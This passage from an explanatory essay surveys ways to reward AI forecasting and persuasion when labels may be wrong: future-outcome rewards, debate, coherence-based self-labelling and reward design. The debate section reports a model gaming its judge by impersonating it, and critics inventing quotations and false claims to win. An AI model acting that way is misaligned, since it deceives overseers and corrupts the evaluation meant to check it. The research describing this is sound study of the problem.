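A trainer can ask about events that haven't happened yet instead of improving the labels. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news published up to a certain date and had it estimate the probability $p$ of a later event. The reward was a logarithmic score, $\log p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-p)$ if it did not, as for the human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. Repeating a reference book therefore helped the model's score only if the book helped it forecast.

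The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 such questions, then tested it on 293 others from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. A related model seven times larger had an average squared error of 0.211.

This approach still depends on a record of what happened. Turtel and colleagues had a separate language model resolve questions using later news and discard those it couldn't resolve confidently. They treat its mistakes as noise, which is reasonable if the mistakes follow no pattern. But if a government routinely understates inflation, a model trained on questions about the inflation rate will learn to predict the official figure.

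An outcome reward also doesn't stop a model from following a consensus. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket and let it search for evidence published before a cutoff date. Polymarket's prices reflect what bettors currently believe. When models could see the price, their forecasts all moved toward it, and none reliably did better than the crowd. Following the price can be reasonable, since a crowd that is usually right is good evidence. But a model that relies on the price will repeat the crowd's mistakes until it learns which kinds of questions the crowd gets wrong.

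Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the price during training. The trained model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its squared error, 0.254, was slightly lower than that of any other model tested. But always answering 50% would have given a squared error of 0.25, and the crowd's was 0.189. The questions were hard to forecast because the researchers had chosen ones that bettors considered uncertain. Still, the result is much better evidence that outcome rewards improve calibration than that they let a model forecast better than the crowd.

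Training only on questions with known outcomes leaves out many questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks a model each day about events expected to resolve the next day. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer when the system checked, so it dropped them from training. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects that developers will have no true outcomes to train on for forecasts of more than a year and will have to rely on human feedback. He suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument lead people to accurate conclusions, then applying those lessons to longer forecasts.

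Measurements and computer-checked proofs can provide rewards for claims that aren't about the future, but they cover few of the claims people argue about. The trainer must pay for each measurement, and a faulty instrument can introduce its own systematic error. For a proof, someone has to translate the claim correctly into formal language.

### Debate

Some claims have neither a good label nor a later outcome to check them against. A trainer can then use a judge model's verdict as the reward, but the model being trained may learn to fool the judge. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker judge accepted its solution. It learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or another participant. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its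 accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a critic tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on stored answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. That may be more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without clean labels can't tell when to stop training.

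Critiques were limited to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that convinced the judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

Debate removes the stored label, so a persuader can't earn reward by predicting what the old survey said. But the judge's own beliefs take the label's place. In mathematics, a critic can point to a faulty step and the judge can check it. At Lake Orrin, the critic would have to convince the judge to trust one sonar survey over a shelf of reference books. If the judge learned the old depth from those books, the persuader will find it easier to argue for 188 meters. Kenton and colleagues warn that outside mathematics, judges may find it much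 harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones.

Stored answers also produced a more accurate model than debate did, as we would expect when most of them are right. The experiment doesn't show how many stored answers would have to be wrong before debate became the better choice. Debate was also slower, because its learning rate was four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver.

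### Labels that a model finds coherent

A model may know enough to label the claims itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ and proposed labels $y_i$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled claims}\bigr) - I(D)$$

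The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express one idea the model understands. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as true. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without a penalty for contradictions, the method sometimes gives every claim the same label.

The search starts with eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck, it also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score.

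A Llama model trained on these labels was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Training on the correct labels gave 92.0%, and training on labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9%. The method was 68.0% accurate at judging which of two chatbot replies was better, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual people. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained on high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

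The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because it shows that a model can reject popular mistakes without any labels. However, good reference works also reject these mistakes, so a model that followed those works would score equally well. The researchers also couldn't check whether Llama had seen the questions before.

Training on the method's labels did less harm than training on equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that systematic errors are worse. A likely explanation is that the method's mistakes are ones the model already makes, so training on them changes little, whereas random errors conflict with what the model knows. The method therefore avoids teaching a model the labelers' errors but leaves the model's own errors in place, including those it learned from the same books as the labelers.

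The method also can't find an idea that isn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. The most prominent idea can also be something other than truth, such as political leaning, as happened with other label-free methods. In the example of the twenty lakes, the old survey's depths are as coherent as the true ones, and the model may predict them from one another more easily. The researchers accept that people would still have to check that the model has understood the task as intended.

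### Designing the persuasion reward

A developer who does use labels can limit the damage through reward design. Putting a date on every claim is a simple measure that protects against outdated labels, but not against labels that were wrong from the start. Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. successfully trained models on dated questions, although neither experiment separates the effect of the dates from that of the outcomes. Requiring dates also reduces coverage because some material has no reliable date, and Turtel et al. excluded articles for that reason.

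The trainer might also withhold the reward when labelers disagree. This removes many ambiguous claims and some careless mistakes, but it leaves in the errors that all the labelers make. If labelers dispute 200 of the 1,000 claims and agree on all twenty lakes, dropping the disputed claims raises the lakes' share of the dataset from 2% to 2.5%. Two of the forecasting systems use a form of this rule when they discard unresolved questions. Their results show that training can work on the remaining questions, but not that the filtering improved it. The rule may also exclude a large share of questions on the subjects where people most want help. Dropping every question without a clear verdict would remove 42% of Vladika and colleagues' medical questions.

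Disputed claims can stay in the dataset if the reward favors calibrated belief instead of the largest possible change. The trainer can adapt the earlier squared-error reward so that it pays for improvement:

$$r = (b_{\text{before}} - L)^2 - (b_{\text{after}} - L)^2$$

If the label is "true", moving a listener from 0.5 to 0.7 earns the persuader a reward of $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. The label no longer has to be 0 or 1, so a claim that experts consider entirely open can have $L = 0.5$. The persuader earns the most on such a claim by leaving the listener undecided. No claims have to be dropped, but the persuader has less reason to be forceful.

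With ordinary labels, the best final belief is still $q$, the probability of a "true" label, so this reward gives little protection against a systematic error. If the trainer knows the error rates and they are the same for every claim, replacing $L$ with the corrected label $\hat{L}$ moves the best final belief from $q$ to $p$. For the claim with the cautious labelers, the listener would end at 65% instead of 46%. The forecasting experiments are good evidence that models can learn from rewards of this type. But a persuader has to get someone else to adopt a probability rather than just state it, and the slow progress of Kenton and colleagues' critic suggests that persuasion is harder to learn.

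Finally, a developer can retract labels that turn out to be wrong. Deleting a label stops it from affecting later training, but the model keeps what it already learned from that label. To undo that, the developer has to return to a version of the model from before the label was used, or continue training with the corrected label and hope that the persuader still argues for the truth often enough to be rewarded for it. Zhu and Kang's database experiment supports correcting labels before training starts, but it didn't test whether later corrections undo the damage.

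Retraction works best if the dataset records the source of every label. When someone discredits the old survey, the developer can suspend all twenty of its claims, which make up 2% of the dataset. Without that record, the developer can fix only the label for the lake that somebody complained about, and the other nineteen labels will keep rewarding the wrong depths.
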